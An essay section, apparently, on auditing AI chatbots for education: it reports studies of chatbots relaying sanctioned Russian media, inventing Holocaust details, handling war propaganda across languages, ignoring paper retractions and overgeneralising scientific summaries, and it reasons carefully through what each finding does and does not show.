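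A student may also have good reasons to read propaganda. When Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from Russian outlets under EU sanctions, three supplied full summaries with links and quotations, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). Such a summary could be useful for a media-studies essay if it explained who runs the outlet. An audit should separately count cases where a chatbot repeats the outlet's claims in answer to a neutral question, which is a different fault.

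### Distorted history

UNESCO's *AI and the Holocaust* (2024) describes how ChatGPT invented a "Holocaust by drowning", in which the Nazis drowned Jews in rivers and lakes, and how Google's Bard made up quotations from witnesses. A pupil might believe either invention because the subject is real and the details sound specific. The examples come with no error rate, and newer systems have replaced the ones that produced them, so they show what a teacher should check for but not how often such errors happen now.

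Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested historical and wartime claims more systematically. They started with Google's Gemma 3 and three versions that other developers had adapted for Ukrainian or Russian. They asked each model, in Ukrainian, Russian and English, about ten disputed narratives, including the claim that Russians and Ukrainians are one people and the denial of atrocities at Bucha. The models had to divide 100% between two opposing accounts.

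The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian propaganda least when the question was in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. A school in Ukraine therefore can't assume that a locally adapted model is safer. However, the study tested too few models to show that adapting a model for Russian generally makes it more resistant. The task, dividing percentages between two accounts, also differs from explaining a war to a pupil, and Kamińska and Klynina found that the format of the prompt affected the results.

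### Retracted papers and overstated summaries

A researcher can catch an invented reference by looking it up, but a retracted paper is harder to catch this way because it exists and may be widely cited. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to judge the quality of 217 articles that had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns. The model assessed each article 30 times, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retraction or the relevant errors. It gave 190 of the articles fairly high scores.

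Thelwall and colleagues then took 61 claims from the retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. It answered positively about two-thirds of the time. Some claims in a retracted paper may still be true, so that share is not an error rate. The model is old, and an assistant that checks a database of retractions could do much better. To show disciplinary bias, an auditor would need to find that a tool misses retractions more often in some fields than in others.

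A summary of a sound paper can still be misleading. If a trial reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in 200 middle-aged men, a chatbot may shorten this to "the drug lowers blood pressure". *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for this kind of overgeneralisation. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B drew broader conclusions than the original text in 26% to 73% of cases. Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

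Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with human summaries of the same research. They describe the models' summaries as nearly five times more likely to contain broad generalisations, but their figure of 4.85 is an odds ratio. If 20% of the human summaries overgeneralised, the odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 1.21, so about 55% of the models' summaries would overgeneralise. That is a little under three times the human rate, which is still a large difference.

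The newest models in that study date from early 2025, so the trend may not have continued. Overstated summaries also affect some readers more than others. If a summary omits that all the participants were American undergraduates, a student in Nepal has less reason to doubt that the finding applies there. Auditors could check whether models omit such limits more often when participants are from the United States than from Nepal.
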